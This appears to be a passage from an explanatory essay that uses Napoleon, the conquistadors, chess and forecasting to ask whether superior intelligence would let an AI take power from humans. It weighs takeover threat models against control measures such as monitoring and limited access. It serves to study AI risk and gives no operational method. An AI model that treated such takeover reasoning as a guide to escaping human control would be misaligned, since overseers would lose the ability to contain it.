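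The level of command matters because leaders at different levels control different things. A captain can stop men from deserting but can't decide whether to invade another country. Ferrara and colleagues measured something close to a captain's daily work and, unsurprisingly, found a clear effect. If they had measured who won the war, the effect of any one captain would have been too small to detect.

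The answer can differ even for the same general, depending on which outcome is measured. Simonton found that personal factors better predicted who won a battle, while circumstances better predicted the balance of casualties. Nolan's evidence about who won the wars is therefore a poor guide to whether Napoleon was good at winning battles, and Arsht's ranking is a poor guide to whether he was good for France.

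The best evidence comes from cases where leaders changed for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as the deaths of captains and presidents. Researchers could look for generals who died or fell ill shortly before a battle, but such cases are rare because a large army has only one commander-in-chief, compared with hundreds of captains. A replacement just before a battle would also show only the effect of that day's command.

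## What famous victories show about the power of intelligence

Studies of captains, kings and coaches suggest that some leaders make a difference, but most of these studies don't show which qualities are responsible. People often assume that Napoleon won because of his intelligence, and some treat victories like his as evidence that anyone much more intelligent than their opponents would defeat them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue about whether this is true because they want to know whether a machine far more intelligent than people could take power from them.

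### From one victory to a general claim

We can conclude from "Napoleon won" that great intelligence gives decisive power only if five things are true. The table gives each an invented probability, assuming that everything above it is true.

| What has to be true | What evidence would support it | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the victories is accurate | Prior documents and the enemy's own reports | 90% |
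| The commander made the difference | Results of other commanders with similar armies | 70% |
| He did it through lasting ability, not luck | A long record, compared with those of all other generals | 80% |
| The ability was mainly intelligence, not nerve, charisma or position | Measures of his intelligence from before he was famous | 60% |
| More intelligence would keep bringing more power, even beyond the human range | Contests in which one side is more intelligent than any human | 50% |

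The chance that all five steps are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15%, so the whole argument probably fails even though each step is at least 50% likely.

More victories would raise the chance only a little. Suppose historians found a dozen more generals with records like Napoleon's and became certain of the first three rows. The chance would rise to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and more victories of the same kind could not raise it further.

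Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, has warned against calculations like this one. He calls their misuse the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A critic can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance. Critics often forget that later steps may become more likely if earlier ones are true, and they ignore other routes to the same conclusion.

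The second warning matters here because 15% is only the chance that this argument works, and its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. If the conclusion had a 40% chance of being true when the argument failed, its total chance would be 15% + (85% × 40%), or 49%. Doubts about Napoleon are therefore a reason to look for better evidence about intelligence, but they don't suggest that it is weak.

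### Were famous leaders unusually intelligent?

Napoleon never took an intelligence test, but in 1926 the American psychologist Catharine Cox published estimates of how he and other famous people would have scored, based on what biographers had written about their early lives. She compared her estimates for 301 people with eminence scores that James McKeen Cattell had compiled in 1903 (Simonton, 1998). Cattell ranked people by how many words biographical dictionaries had devoted to them (Walberg, 1979, *Childhood and Eminence*), so his scores measured fame rather than skill.

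Cox found that the more eminent people tended to have higher estimated intelligence. Simonton reanalysed her data in 1976 and concluded that this correlation was an artifact of unreliable data and, especially, of how she had sampled people from different periods.

Both problems could produce a false correlation. Biographers collect more childhood stories about more famous people. If Cox had only two facts about a boy, she had little reason to place him far above average, but among fifty facts she might find several signs of brilliance. Fame could therefore have raised the estimates. As for sampling, if people from one century were both more eminent and better documented than people from another, eminence and estimated intelligence would be correlated in the whole sample, even if they were unrelated within each century.

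Simonton later got a different result from Cox's data. Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, analysed 282 of the people and found that eminence increased with estimated intelligence. They added information about the people's early health, but the intelligence estimates still came from biographies. The link may be real, but these estimates can't firmly establish it.

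Everyone in Cox's sample was already famous, so the evidence is hard to interpret even if the estimates are right. Being tall greatly helps someone become a professional basketball player, but the shorter professionals must have other strengths, so height predicts success less well among professionals. Intelligence could likewise help people become famous commanders without predicting which of them become the most famous.

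Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using test scores from before people's careers began. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reproduce scores from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Economists had matched these scores with the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
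|---|---|
| Chief executives of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would score in the top 0.1%. Instead, leaders scored lower on average than doctors.

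The test's scale did not go high enough for this comparison. The Swedish army marked it on a nine-point scale whose top mark was two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could have averaged three standard deviations above it. The table also shows only who gets a job and doesn't measure how well they do it. Barak and Edelman reply that firms would probably hire more intelligent chief executives if it were worthwhile, given how much they pay them. But executives of larger firms did score higher, as we should expect if intelligence helps, although larger firms may attract better-qualified candidates for other reasons.

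A similar study of generals would need test scores from their youth and the results of several comparable battles for each. Modern armies have the scores, but few of their generals have fought enough battles. The nearest evidence is the study of European monarchs, in which lower cognitive ability seemed to explain most of the harm that inbred rulers did. That study is more informative about incapable leaders than about brilliant ones.

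### Why 1812 does not show that intelligence is weak

Historians choose both famous victories and famous defeats for their extreme results, and explain them afterwards. This limits what Napoleon's invasion of Russia can show about the power of intelligence. People who doubt that power can point out that he was presumably about as intelligent in 1812 as at Austerlitz, and he still lost nearly his whole army.

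Russia also had intelligent leaders in 1812. Before the invasion, Barclay and Chuikevich had worked out that Napoleon needed a quick, decisive battle and that Russia should deny him one. Their reasoning was good, so the campaign could equally serve as an example of intelligence succeeding. When both sides have intelligent leaders, one side will still lose. To learn how much intelligence is worth, a historian would have to know how much the two sides differed in it.

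The record of human wars also can't show the effect of an advantage that no human has had. Suppose that one standard deviation of intelligence raises a general's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Five more standard deviations might raise it to 80%, or the chance might never rise above 56%. Either possibility is consistent with the results of ordinary and gifted generals.

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, disagrees that people are too alike to be informative. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she points out that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur, by rough guesses from an online forum, is only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Computers needed about four decades to get from amateur to world-champion level. Grace argues that if human abilities vary this much, we should already be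 able to see what intelligence does for people, and she thinks the effects look modest. For example, people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about 10 to 1, ignoring draws, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 2,000 points therefore gives odds of about 100,000 to 1. The gifted generals in the earlier invented example won 70% of their even battles, which corresponds to a lead of only about 150 points.

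People can differ enormously in skill at one task. Chess shows the difference because players start with equal pieces, but armies rarely start equal. Promotion also removes many of the worst officers before they command anything. Income is an imperfect test too, since many intelligent people don't try to get rich, and even more don't try to get power.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Conquests in which a few hundred men defeated an empire seem stronger evidence, because the size of the armies can't explain them. Kokotajlo (2020), who writes about AI forecasting, cited three as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon (*Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a Macmillan textbook chapter). Two years later he controlled the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in the 1530s. Afonso de Albuquerque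 seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that a small force with better technology and more cunning than its opponents can "occasionally" conquer a large region, even if neither advantage is overwhelming.

Kokotajlo's choice of famous cases matters for estimating how often to expect such conquests, but not for showing that they are possible, since one genuine case is enough for that. In the discussion after a later talk (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*), he estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. He said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too, and that the conquistadors were almost wiped out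 in battle several times.

Most of those parties never found an empire to attack, so they were not quite failed conquests. Kokotajlo also knew about Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that there would be similar cases, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. Testing a guess this way is better than fitting a theory to cases he already knew, but a search for successful conquerors was unlikely to find the unsuccessful ones.

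The most common objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that an empire with a tenth of its former strength would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. His critics answered that a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by far more than its population. They added that Albuquerque mostly captured ports and did not conquer whole civilisations.

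The Spaniards also had many local allies. Kokotajlo says that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, which would mean an army of 30,000 if 600 were Spaniards. He thinks this supports his view that conquest is mainly diplomacy, in which each victory brings allies for the next. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that many local peoples were already hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, may have been using him as much as he was using them. Crediting Cortés alone would then be an attribution error.

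Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning mostly to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had already been conquering and raiding elsewhere. He doesn't claim that they were more intelligent than the people they conquered, and he thinks it would be too great a coincidence for one small part of Europe to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. He suggests that an AI's intelligence would "perhaps" give it the same benefits as experience. We can't use the conquests to test that suggestion, because neither side had a known advantage in intelligence.

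### Planning, tools and power

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would help much with long-term strategy. They argue that the further ahead someone plans, the less extra skill helps, because too many people and accidents can affect the result. Weather forecasters with powerful computers do much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as they look further ahead. They expect the same of plans for running a company or taking over the world.

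The dated military plans fit this idea fairly well. Napoleon's forecast the night before Austerlitz was right, but in a letter five days before Marengo he was wrong about where he would fight. The Russians planned only the first part of their retreat in detail. But these are only three campaigns, and Chuikevich's general advice remained useful for months, even though he could not have predicted where the army would be.

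Short-term skill can also add up. Suppose two sides fight 101 small, independent contests, and one side has a 55% chance of winning each. That side has about an 84% chance of winning most of them, even if nobody plans beyond the next contest. Limits on long-term planning therefore don't prove that a more intelligent side would gain little power.

Barak and Edelman add that an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. They expect that a firm run entirely by AI would have little or no advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Their own example of chess gives some reason to doubt this. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.

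Grace argues instead that people owe most of their power to their society. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary American who can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from the intelligence of millions of other people. Even a genius in a modern society adds only a little to what everyone else has done. Grace writes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

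Napoleon's victories fit this argument too, since he won them with soldiers, muskets and roads that other people had provided. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at learning what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. She considers human extinction or a similar disaster caused by AI "a reasonable concern", though she sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

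In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also think that human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence confuse the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor use *capability* and *power* instead, and argue that people can keep power over highly capable systems through methods such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs.

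After Waterloo, the British held Napoleon on St Helena, a remote Atlantic island, with a garrison on land and warships offshore. He had much the same mind as when he won at Austerlitz, but he had no army, and he stayed on the island until he died.

But Napoleon's enemies had been less careful in 1814, when they sent him to Elba, close to Italy. He escaped and landed in France in March 1815 with about 1,000 men. The soldiers sent to stop him joined him, and he was back in power in Paris within three weeks. They followed him because he had been their emperor. An equally intelligent stranger would probably have ended up in prison, so Napoleon's return is weak evidence that a clever prisoner needs only one careless guard.

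Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares take the opposite view from Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue in their book that people would lose control of a superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The chapter about a conflict with such an AI is titled "We'd Lose", and in its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with one "a dicey affair".

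Yudkowsky often argues from chess, and the case he makes with Soares doesn't rest on famous generals. An amateur playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky may therefore be right about AI even if Napoleon was merely lucky. His comparison depends on the world being enough like chess for a much better player to find a winning move, which Barak, Edelman and Grace doubt. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they don't settle, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the journalist Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was "normal".

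### Results that hindsight cannot change

Games avoid many of the problems with military history because the players agree on the rules and scoring before they start. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could tell who had won from the score, without relying on the winner's account. The New Atlantis' *The Human Checkmate* reports that Kasparov won only one of the six games, a year after beating an earlier version of the machine.

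Six games are few enough for luck to matter. In a longer match, the Go program AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol (Mind Matters, 2021). If the programs had been equally good, the chance of this would have been about one in a million trillion trillion. In Fermi's story about generals, by comparison, the chance of five straight wins was one in 32. The programs also played on the same board with the same stones, so neither had an advantage comparable to a general's better army.

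Barak and Edelman write that even the best human chess players can't meaningfully compete with software on an ordinary laptop. This supports the claim that, at least in some games, increasing skill beyond the human range can still bring more wins.

War differs from chess and Go in important ways. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters, calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Chess and Go players can see every piece, but Napoleon lost track of a whole Austrian army before Marengo. Barak and Edelman add that a program in training can return to an earlier position and try another move. A general can't, and his opponent may also retreat, find allies or burn the food.

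Some games are closer to war and politics. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported results for Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Negotiating alliances is closer to what Cortés did in Mexico, although the Diplomacy players risked only losing a game.

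In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the chance of real events, such as a ceasefire before a certain date. The organisers record the estimates, so nobody can later claim to have given a different one, and score them after that date. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

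The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run large tournaments of this kind for an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the ordinary participants did better on intelligence and knowledge tests than about 70% of the public, and the best forecasters did better than about 80%. So intelligence seems to help, but most people who score that highly are not outstanding forecasters. Barak and Edelman also cite Tetlock's advice to focus on questions of medium difficulty, because simple rules are enough for the easiest questions and even a sophisticated model can do no better than chance on the most uncertain ones.

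Forecasting is still very different from command, because a forecaster doesn't have to bring about the ceasefire he predicts, and the two armies don't change their plans to prove him wrong.

War games could test command more directly. An army could give the same battle to fifty officers, assign their sides at random, and collect their plans before play begins. It could then compare their results with their scores on the intelligence tests they took when they enlisted. Because many commanders would fight the same battle, researchers could measure the commander effect and how closely it was related to intelligence. But nobody would be hungry or afraid of dying, and the soldiers would always obey. A war game would miss much of what Dragomirov, who had led troops in battle, thought was most important.
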